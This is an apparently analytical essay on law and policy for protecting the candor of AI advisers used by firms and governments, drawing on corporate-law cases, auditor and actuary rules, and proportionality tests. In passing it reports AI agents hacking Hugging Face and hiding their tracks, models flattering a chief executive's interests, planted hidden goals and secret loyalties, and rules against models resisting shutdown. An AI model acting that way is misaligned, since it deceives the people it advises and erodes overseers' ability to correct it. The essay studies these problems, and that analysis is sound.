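In the early 20th century, American courts often struck down economic regulation for violating freedom of contract, as the Supreme Court did with a limit on bakers' hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The Court stopped doing this in the 1930s and now upholds almost any economic regulation with a rational purpose. Property and contract are therefore mainly political arguments against overriding a firm's control of its adviser, and probably not serious legal obstacles.

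### The freedom to take business risks

Suppose a drug project has a 40% chance of gaining $100 million and a 60% chance of losing $40 million. It will probably fail, but it is worth $16 million on average (40 − 24). Directors who had to pay for failures themselves would reject it. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, therefore apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. Shareholders who sue over a decision that went badly must first overcome that presumption.

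The rule protects a company's freedom to take risks, but gives little protection to directors who don't learn what those risks are. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. None of them had read the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market price. The state legislature thought this too harsh and in 1986 let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

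Directors must also try in good faith to learn about the company's main dangers. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received test results showing contamination but that the board never heard about them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who let managers tune an AI adviser to leave out such results might face a similar claim.

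A candid adviser could tell the drug company that its project will probably fail and still recommend it, so candor does not limit the company's freedom to take risks. But it may increase the legal risk to directors. If an adviser objects to 10% of good plans, a company that approves 1,000 good plans will have 100 objections on file. Some of those plans will fail through bad luck, and shareholders' lawyers will quote the objections. The business judgment rule should protect the directors in most of these cases, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even when they win. A law that punished companies for ignoring their advisers would make the problem much worse.

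### Trade secrets and private questions

An AI adviser that has read a company's files can reveal the company's costs, plans and weaknesses, so the company has good reason to keep outsiders away from the adviser. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government must pay for them if it takes them. But the Court also held that a company has no right to payment if it hands over data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing that the government may disclose the data. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

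Publication is a much bigger legal problem than confidential inspection, which banks already accept from their examiners. Under a rule against telling an adviser to hide bad news from the board, a firm would not have to reveal anything to outsiders unless somebody had to prove a violation.

Companies may also want to keep their questions private, but they probably have less privacy than they think. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording conversations between Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, and Anthropic's Claude. Prosecutors had accused Heppner of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a subpoena, he used Claude to work out possible defenses and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized the documents when it searched his home.

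Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, and work-product protection, which covers materials prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected both claims because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. He also cited another judge's finding that people who use a public AI platform lack substantial privacy interests in the conversations it stores. But Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

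A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on the day Rakoff first announced his decision, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing for employment discrimination and had used ChatGPT to help draft her filings. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so using it did not count as showing her work to her opponents.

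The rulings conflict less than they seem, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner was not. The law firm Venable argues in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) that commentators have exaggerated Rakoff's decision, which applied ordinary rules of privilege. NAAG reports that the law professor Jonah Perlin and others worry that Rakoff's reasoning about terms of service could extend to search engines and cloud storage. Both cases involved consumer products, and courts have not yet decided what happens when a lawyer directs a client to use a business system with strong confidentiality terms.

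Most business advice has never been legally privileged. If a chief executive asks a colleague by email whether closing a factory will endanger its neighbors, the neighbors can usually obtain the email in a lawsuit about the closure. The same is probably true of a question to an AI adviser. A duty to keep these conversations would therefore take little legal privacy from a company, though it would stop the company from deleting them.

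Fear of lawsuits can also keep executives from asking awkward questions, as it did at DuPont. *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at K&L Gates, advises clients to use AI only on a lawyer's documented instructions and under strong confidentiality terms. If courts accept this arrangement, companies will be able to ask frank questions about lawsuits with less legal risk than questions about product safety.

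### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in its advertising to prevent deception. Courts are stricter when the subject is contested. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation.

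Advice inside a company is different because it carries no message from the company to anyone else, and a chief executive who dislikes it can stop reading it. The model's supplier has a better objection, since training involves many choices about tone and emphasis, some of which may count as the supplier's own expression. The law on this is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves decisions about content to AI is still making an expressive choice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

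The strength of a firm's claim would depend largely on how lawmakers worded a candor rule. A law requiring every adviser to warn directors about climate change would dictate what the adviser says, but a law forbidding managers to make an adviser omit risks it would otherwise report would not. Even under the second law, an official who punished omissions about climate change but ignored those about labor costs would favor some views over others. The official could avoid much of this problem by comparing the adviser's answers when only a superior's interest changes, because that comparison would not require an opinion on which answer is right.

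### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered giving owners of computers and software a stronger defense against government restrictions. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law. It lets state and local governments restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

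The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Its examples include addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public. The government actions it covers include conditions, tests and permits, so a compulsory test of an adviser's candor might have to meet this standard.

A rule for every company in Montana would probably fail, because flattering a restaurant owner endangers hardly anyone. A rule against hiding a dangerous fault at a large dam would have a better chance, but the state would still need to show that liability or a duty to keep records would not be enough. A manager who deceives only the company's directors is not obviously deceiving the public, unless the company repeats the falsehood to its customers or investors.

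The act has large gaps. It does not bind the federal government, and because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could make an exception for candor. It requires a risk management policy where AI helps control critical infrastructure. However, it exempts systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content, and most AI advisers would probably qualify. An earlier title of the bill mentioned shutdown capabilities for such infrastructure, but legislators replaced these with the risk policy.

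Similar bills have made slow progress elsewhere. A New Hampshire bill with the same standard went to further study instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it as of August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page. South Carolina legislators have also introduced a similar bill.

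Supporters of these laws have less reason to oppose a candor rule if it bans a particular kind of concealment than if it requires an adviser to pass a test before use. Barkley and Chinault argue in *right to compute explained* that the state should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing power, and should not make people ask permission to use lawful tools. A ban on concealment regulates conduct, whereas a required test is much closer to the permission they oppose.

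### When the manager is not the owner

All these arguments are the company's to make, but managers often make them on its behalf. Suppose a chief executive who owns 1% of a company tunes its AI adviser to support a takeover that raises the chief executive's pay by $5 million and costs the company $100 million. The chief executive gains $4 million overall, while the other shareholders lose $99 million. The models in So and Imas's experiment showed a similar bias toward the chief executive's bonus without anyone asking for it.

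The company owns the adviser and wants honest advice about the takeover, so protecting the adviser's candor enforces the owner's wishes and doesn't require overriding them. The board can forbid managers to alter the adviser in their own favor, and can put someone who does not answer to the chief executive in charge of the adviser's instructions.

Boards may neglect to do this, partly because many directors owe their seats to the chief executive. The law could help by setting a default rule that applies unless the company's owners vote to drop it. Directors alone should not have that choice. In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron set aside its code of ethics so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with the company. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, which helped hide the losses that later destroyed Enron.

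A shareholder vote is a weaker safeguard where one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta despite owning a small minority of the shares. In such cases, the law could require the consent of most of the other shareholders, as Delaware companies often do for deals with a controlling shareholder. This would still protect shareholders from each other without overriding them all.

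An override is needed when fully informed shareholders would approve of the concealment. DuPont's shareholders, for example, might have preferred an adviser that never mentioned the health of people near the plant, and a rule they could waive would not have helped those people.

### Warehouses, auditors, lawyers and actuaries

Lawmakers have long limited what companies may do with their own property, and more recently what they may do to professionals they pay. The table gives four American examples and shows how narrow the limits are.

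| Rule | Control the company lost | Control it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois grain warehouse law, 1871 | Charging more than a maximum price; keeping its stocks secret | Running the warehouse and earning what it could within the maximum |
| Auditor rules under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Letting managers choose or mislead the auditor; buying most kinds of consulting from the auditor | Choosing the auditor through independent directors; making its own business decisions |
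| Lawyer rules under the same act, 2003 | Letting managers keep a lawyer's report of serious wrongdoing from the board | Deciding, through the board, how to respond |
| Appointed actuary rules for property insurers, from about 1990 | Replacing the actuary without telling the regulator about disagreements | Choosing the actuary; deciding which risks to insure |

Grain farmers needed protection because nearly all their crops passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the grain warehouses and agreed on prices. When Illinois capped the prices, the warehouse owners Munn and Scott charged more and were fined $100. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), reasoning that people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. It called such property "affected with a public interest", a phrase from a 17th-century English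 judge.

*Munn* is the classic precedent for regulating dominant firms, but it supports regulating their prices much better than regulating the advice they receive. The warehouse owners knew what they were charging, and a candid adviser would not have made them charge less. The duty to publish weekly stock figures was closer to a duty of candor, though it covered what the firms told others rather than what advisers told them. The historian William Cronon recounts in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991) that Munn and Scott had fooled inspectors by building floors near the tops of some bins and covering them with grain. Little evidence isolates the law's effect on what farmers paid. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court abandoned the idea that the public may regulate only a special class of businesses, so the phrase from *Munn* no longer singles out dominant firms.

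The rules on auditors followed the collapse of Enron in December 2001. Its shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, and many employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, so an honest audit could have cost it both fees. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also forbids a company's officers from coercing or misleading an auditor to make the accounts misleading, which is the closest any rule for human professionals comes to a ban on tampering with an adviser.

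Evidence of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effect is mixed. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after 2002 but did more to improve their figures through business decisions, such as cutting research. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed the research in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reports seem to have improved, but that it is hard to attribute this to the act.

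Better evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each mattered. The auditors also reported to the state regulator, and a factory manager who alone received honest readings would have had much less reason to cut pollution.

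Sarbanes–Oxley also covers lawyers, because investors had suffered when lawyers knew of wrongdoing at a company but did not tell its board. A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation of securities law must tell the company's chief legal officer, and must go to the directors if that officer does not respond adequately. The lawyer may also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in some cases, but does not have to. The SEC has hardly ever enforced the rule, and there is little evidence that it has changed lawyers' behavior. The rule is also narrow. General Motors' own inquiry in 2014 found that company lawyers had handled lawsuits over its faulty ignition switch for years without alerting the general counsel, but the rule probably did not apply to them.

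The actuary's protection is the most useful model for AI because it covers replacement. In the 1980s several American insurers failed, partly because they had set aside too little money to pay claims. Policyholders and accident victims waited for payment, and other insurers had to cover much of the cost. State regulators then required property insurers to get a yearly opinion from an actuary on whether they had set aside enough. An insurer that replaces this actuary must tell the regulator within five business days. It must then report any disagreements over the opinion in the previous two years and ask the departing actuary to confirm or dispute its account. A company that replaces an AI adviser after an unwelcome forecast does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

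Gaver and Paterson (2001) found that financially weak insurers understated their likely claims less when large accounting firms supplied both the auditor and the actuary. But insurers chose these firms themselves, and insurers with less to hide may have been more willing to hire them.

A company can defeat this kind of protection, as happened in Britain. Britain had required life insurers to appoint an actuary since the 1970s, but at Equitable Life, Roy Ranson was both appointed actuary and chief executive from 1991 to 1997. The company had made promises it could not afford. It stopped taking new customers in 2000 and later cut the value of its policies, which hurt about a million people. An AI adviser similarly lacks independence from a chief executive who writes its instructions.

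The rules for auditors, lawyers and actuaries each cover a specific subject and leave the company free to consult anyone else about it. They support a similarly narrow override of a firm's control over its adviser, such as one covering an insurer's reserves. The rules work partly because a professional can lose a license for lying, so a comparable rule for AI would have to punish the people who alter the adviser.

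### The power to stop a faulty adviser

A company can also argue that it needs to control its AI adviser for safety. The adviser may be badly mistaken, or an intruder may have altered it, and someone must be able to correct it or switch it off. A law that protected the adviser from its owner could leave a dangerous fault in place.

AI companies are making the same argument about their most powerful systems. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Under the draft, models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not hide records of their actions from human auditors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail at a task rather than break the code. In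 Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cited a July incident as a reason for urgency, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

The argument is decisive against any law that would freeze an adviser. Suppose a fault in the adviser costs a company $1 million a day and a regulator takes 30 days to approve a repair. If the company has to keep using the adviser in the meantime, it loses $30 million. If it can switch the adviser off at once, and the lost advice is worth $100,000 a day, it loses $3 million.

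A ban on training an adviser to flatter is a much smaller limit. The company could still correct the adviser's mistakes and stop it at any moment, for any reason. The ban might make the power to stop more useful, because people who decide whether to shut down a system depend on honest reports about it. Microsoft apparently sees no conflict between candor and control. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company plans to test whether models avoid false reassurance and unsupported claims about causes.

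Microsoft's draft also limits its customers, who may adapt a model to their needs but cannot override the draft's rules on human control. A company that rents such a model would therefore accept a limit that its supplier places on its control for safety reasons. That company would find it hard to argue that no outsider may ever limit its control, though it can refuse a supplier's terms more easily than a law. Microsoft has not yet trained a model on the draft, and admits that written objectives alone cannot ensure that models behave as intended, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

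Banning flattery is hard because an owner uses the same tools to correct an adviser as to corrupt it. If an adviser keeps giving plans a 30% chance of failure, retraining it to be more optimistic corrects an error when 10% of those plans fail, but hides the danger when 30% do. A company can tell which of these has happened after a few hundred ordinary decisions, but not for disasters that happen once in fifty years.

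A law against improper changes to the model can apply to the people who make them, so that the model accepts every correction and a manager has to answer for the bad ones. The model should not be trained to resist corrections that it thinks would make it flatter its owner, because it would then have to judge which corrections to accept and might reject a necessary one. Microsoft's draft also forbids such resistance.

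## Choosing a protection and an enforcer

A legislature that wants to protect candor can choose measures ranging from making an owner keep records to partly removing the adviser from the owner's control. Courts in Canada, Britain and much of Europe face a similar choice whenever a government restricts someone's rights for a good cause, and they use a proportionality test to decide whether the restriction goes too far.

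### The proportionality test

*An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) explains the test as Lord Reed, a UK Supreme Court judge, summarized it in a 2013 case. A court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, and whether a milder measure could have achieved it nearly as well. The court then weighs the likely benefit against the harm to the people whose rights the measure limits. The grounds for a public claim to candor concern only the importance of the aim, so a legislature must still ask whether each measure works, whether a milder one would do, and whether the gain is worth the intrusion.

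In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court overturned a Treasury ban that stopped every financial firm in the UK from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The Treasury had imposed the ban to hinder Iran's nuclear program. The court held, by five votes to four, that the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. A candor law that covered one company and ignored equally dangerous rivals would have the same defect.

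Reed warned judges not to press the question about milder measures too far, since a clever judge can nearly always think of one. But the question matters a great deal when several measures are available, because the benefit of a severe measure is only what it adds to a mild one. Suppose a bank has a 0.5% chance of failing each year and its failure would cost outsiders $20 billion, for an average loss of $100 million a year. Keeping records of the bank's AI adviser would prevent 4% of that loss and cost $1 million a year. A required adviser that the bank may not alter would prevent 8% and cost $6 million a year. Either measure alone is worth its cost. But if the two together would prevent 9%, adding the required adviser to the records would prevent only another $5 million in losses a year at a cost of $6 million, so the legislature should require only the records.

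A ministry has no human rights, so the test doesn't strictly apply to a government's own adviser. It is still useful there, because every limit on the adviser makes it a little harder for elected leaders to govern.

### Six measures

The table lists six measures, starting with the least intrusive.

| Measure | Power the owner loses | Ground that could justify it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
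| Keeping records of instructions and advice | Deleting the evidence | Democratic accountability, systemic importance, or harm to others from a specific danger | Principals may avoid awkward questions | Nobody reads the records |
| Purchase terms | Buying any model on any terms | Democratic accountability, since the public pays | Fewer suppliers and more paperwork | The buyer enforces the terms only when it wants to |
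| A second adviser that answers to a board or legislature | Being the only one with advice based on the files | Democratic accountability or systemic importance | Another system to pay for and keep secure | It doesn't get the files |
| Outside testing | Deciding which faults to look for | Democratic accountability or systemic importance | Outsiders see sensitive material | The owner changes the adviser after it passes |
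| A ban on training or instructing an adviser to misstate its assessment | Using the adviser to mislead its principal | Any of the three, for serious decisions | Managers may hesitate to make honest corrections | Motives are hard to prove |
| A required adviser that the owner may not alter alone | Instructing, retraining or replacing the adviser without someone else's consent | Systemic importance or catastrophic harm to others | Slow repairs, and one fault shared by many institutions | The principal consults it and ignores it |

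Requiring records would leave the owner free to ask anything, instruct the adviser however they like and ignore the answers. To be useful, the records must include every version of the instructions and the name of whoever approved it. If the owner asks a question more than once, they must also include every answer, even those the owner disliked. Keeping the records secret for some years would protect most sensitive questions. But records deter only people who expect to be alive and still in their jobs when somebody reads them. Most of DuPont's 1984 directors had died or retired before the public learned about C8.

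Purchase terms are conditions in a government's contract with a supplier, such as a requirement to disclose a model's standing instructions. They are milder than a law that binds every supplier, because a supplier can refuse the sale. But they give the public no control over a private firm's adviser unless the firm itself sells to the government.

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget estimates. The president kept a separate budget office and full control over it. A board or legislature could likewise add a second AI adviser without changing the first. If both advisers used the same underlying model, they would share many of its mistakes, but only the first would have its owner's instructions. A large difference between their answers to the same question would therefore be a sign of tampering.

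Outside testing can find biases that nobody intended, such as the tilt toward a chief executive's bonus in So and Imas's experiment. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former US consumer protection officials, lists questions that a tester could put to a supplier, including how the company separates measures of accuracy from measures of user satisfaction, what it changed after finding sycophancy, and which executive is responsible. The list is about consumer chatbots, so a tester of a ministry's adviser would also need to ask who writes the ministry's instructions to it. The system can attach a fingerprint to each answer to show that the owner has not altered the adviser since the test. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the instructions and model files, that changes if anyone edits them.

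A ban on misstatement is the mildest measure that makes corrupting an adviser illegal. The others only make it easier to discover or less useful. A workable ban would apply to people who alter an adviser knowing that the change will hide a serious risk from its principal. It would allow the instruction "keep the report to one page" but not "do not mention that depositors may leave". The ban should also cover removing documents for the same purpose, because an adviser that never receives bad news cannot be made to misstate it. An honest manager who corrects a pessimistic adviser could defend the change by showing how often the adviser's forecasts had been wrong.

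The required adviser is much more intrusive. Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who called it "extremely dangerous" that a military AI agent might suddenly stop working because of safeguards its supplier built in. He was talking about AI that carries out tasks. An adviser that stops working is usually less dangerous, but a ministry that must consult it before acting would be stuck until somebody repaired it. Most of this danger would be removed if the owner could switch the adviser off alone but needed a second signature before putting a changed version into use. Even so, a legislature should want evidence that milder measures have failed before it requires an adviser.

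### A head of government's adviser

If a president's staff write the instructions for the AI adviser that the president consults on budgets, appointments and wars, they have a reason to make it agreeable, because they depend on the president's favor. Citizens have a claim to the adviser's candor on all these subjects because the president is accountable to them, and the claim is stronger for war because war endangers others. The president has a strong claim to choose the adviser, but only a weak claim to have it conceal the effects of a decision.

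Records pass the test easily. Without them, voters and investigators cannot find out what the president knew. No milder measure would work, and delaying publication keeps the burden small. A ban on staff hiding facts from the president without written approval also passes, because it places no burden on the president. In the United States, the Constitution would probably prevent the law from restricting the president's own instructions, so the law could only require a record of them.

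Outside testing passes if it takes place before purchase and after major changes, using invented files that contain no secrets. Purchase terms pass if someone outside the White House can check whether the supplier meets them. A second adviser for the legislature is worth having on budgets, where it can see most of the same figures. It would help less on war plans unless the executive shared intelligence with it. A required adviser fails because a president who distrusted it would go around it, and the milder measures would already have provided most of the benefit.

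### A systemically important bank's risk adviser

A large bank uses an AI adviser to estimate how much it would lose if interest rates rose. Managers gain from estimates that leave them room to take risks, and they may change the model to get them, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Because the bank is systemically important, the public has a claim to candid advice about anything that could bring it down. The bank replies that it must be free to improve its own models.

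Records alone would have changed little at Silicon Valley Bank, because managers proposed the change openly. A second adviser would have kept reporting breaches that the board's risk committee already knew about, and nobody was obliged to respond to them. Outside testing would therefore help most if the results went to the bank's supervisor, and the supervisor had a deadline to order a correction or explain in writing why none was needed.

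Record-keeping, a second adviser for the risk committee and outside testing all pass the test for this bank, because running two models and testing both would cost far less than a failure. A ban on changes meant to hide a breach also passes, because the existing rules protect the risk officer but not the officer's model. Requiring a particular adviser fails, because it would add little to the other measures and expose every bank that used it to the same mistakes. The bank can still choose its supplier, and it can improve its models whenever it likes, provided it records what changed.

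### A dominant retailer's marketing adviser

A retailer with 60% of a country's grocery sales asks its AI adviser whether a $50 million advertising campaign will work. The adviser flatters the marketing chief, and the campaign fails. The shareholders lose $50 million, but almost nobody else loses anything, because the retailer holds no public power and will survive the failed campaign.

Shoppers and farmers may have serious complaints about the high prices and harsh terms of a company this powerful. A more candid marketing adviser might tell the company that it could raise prices further. Competition and consumer law deal with high prices and harsh terms directly, so the case for protection fails before any of the six measures needs to be considered. The board can protect shareholders from flattered managers by controlling the adviser's instructions itself.

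The verdict depends on what is being decided, not on which department is deciding it. If the same company asked whether a batch of baby formula was contaminated, harm to others would be a good ground, and a duty to keep the answer and a ban on hiding it would probably both pass.

### A small firm's assistant

The owner of a bakery with eight employees asks an AI assistant whether to open a second shop. The assistant encourages her, the shop fails, and two people lose their jobs. The failure harms them, but the owner also loses her savings, so she already has a strong reason to want honest advice.

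A duty to keep records would do little good here, and at $200 a year for each of five million small firms, it would cost $1 billion a year. The state also has a milder option that leaves the bakery alone, which is to punish suppliers that advertise objective advice and knowingly sell flattery, so no override passes the test. A small company that operates a dam above a town, however, should not be exempt because of its size, since the law should treat similar dangers alike, as in the Bank Mellat case.

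### Officials as judges of truth

Testing an adviser for candor seems to require someone who knows the truth. The US government has tried to set a standard for the AI models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Almost anyone who wants candid advice could support that. The other principle requires models to be neutral and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

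The order gives some fair examples of inaccuracy, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable concepts. Suppose an agency asks why banks reject black applicants for mortgages more often than white ones. A candid model would discuss income, credit history and discrimination, and how good the evidence is for each. Because of the order, a supplier may decide it is safer to train the model to leave discrimination out, even though the order is meant to make models truthful.

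The order also does little to restrict officials, who are best placed to corrupt a model's advice. Its neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An official who tells a model to support the agency's policy is prompting it, and so falls largely within the exception.

In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and let users report violations. They may ask a supplier for its model's standing instructions and the results of its bias tests. The memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies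 to apply the principles to them where practicable. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. For purchased models, the information it calls for comes from suppliers and does not include instructions that agency staff add later.

The rules changed again on October 19, 2026, when a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) took effect. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a supplier must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model put accuracy and objectivity first, and must warn the government within seven days of any major change that makes the model less truthful. This is a useful protection for candor, but it applies only to changes the contractor makes. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own agreements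 and does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally.

The clause also lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and says the changes show how unworkable that requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could call any content they dislike ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version is better balanced, but warns that an official could still use it to coerce a supplier.

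The Pentagon has its own version. In a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. R Street asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. There may be no agreed answer until years later, if ever. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that later Pentagon guidance makes the unbiased-AI principles mandatory in contracts and gives suppliers 15 business days to respond when notified of a suspect answer.

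These rules show that a government can make a supplier disclose instructions, report changes and submit to tests as conditions of sale. They also show the danger of letting the people who receive the advice decide which answers are true. A tester can avoid most of that danger by changing only the official's interest and comparing the model's answers. The budget office's memorandum already mentions similar tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The tester can also score forecasts against later events. Neither method catches a model that gives everyone the same false account of history, but having officials decide which account is true would probably be worse.

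### An evaluator under Congress

Even a good test doesn't help if nobody wants to run it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch will look for some biases in its AI but not others. Security agencies have a strong reason to look for a model that favors its supplier or a foreign government, but no such reason to look for one that favors the officials they work for. According to the essay, every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models for the government belongs to the executive branch.

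The essay concerns secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests wherever it can. It adds that the executive has the power to obtain such a model. The government is a large customer, with Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each for four AI companies. It also decides who may export or buy advanced chips, brings antitrust cases and approves products for government use. Nobody would have to ask for a loyal model, because companies that depend on an official's goodwill learn to anticipate what the official wants. Government testing can make this worse, because a company that knows which answers the testers prefer can train its model to give them.

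Recent events support the point about leverage. After an appeals court let the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). But the claim that the executive has no incentive to check is a little too strong. A cabinet secretary may want to know whether a model secretly favors the White House, and a new president will want to know whether it still favors the last one. Still, officials under a serving president gain little by showing that the president's adviser flatters him.

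The foundation proposes that Congress put an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test models the government uses. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation thinks AI companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to insert a hidden loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

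That reply would be truthful only if the evaluator had deep access. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and challenged auditors to find it. Auditors who could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask it questions failed. A flattering instruction is much easier to find, because somebody wrote it in plain English. An evaluator with the instruction records could catch this most likely form of tampering without access to the model's internals.

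GAO has already examined some military AI. Its October review covered 10 of more than 300 Pentagon projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The review relied on what officials said about their projects, so a candor evaluator would need to test the systems themselves. GAO also found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, which suggests that a department may lose interest in checking itself.

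Congress has interests of its own. When the president's party controls it, its leaders may not want to learn that the president's adviser is a flatterer. When the opposing party controls it, its leaders may describe ordinary policy instructions as disloyalty to the law. GAO is better protected from these pressures than a committee because its head serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that GAO's head may not exercise executive power, since Congress can remove him. An evaluator at GAO could test the adviser and publish embarrassing findings, but punishment would have to come from the courts, the voters or Congress through its control of spending.

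For a bank, the supervisor is a more natural enforcer than Congress, because it already has inspectors inside the bank and can order changes. Any enforcer will also depend on tips. An engineer who is ordered to add a flattering sentence knows about it months before any tester does, so a candor law should protect engineers who report such orders.

### Auditors that AI companies hire

Recent American policy relies mostly on auditors that the AI companies choose themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models, an internal team should check the monitoring, an outside auditor should check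 it again, and an independent board committee should oversee them all. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by January 31, 2027.

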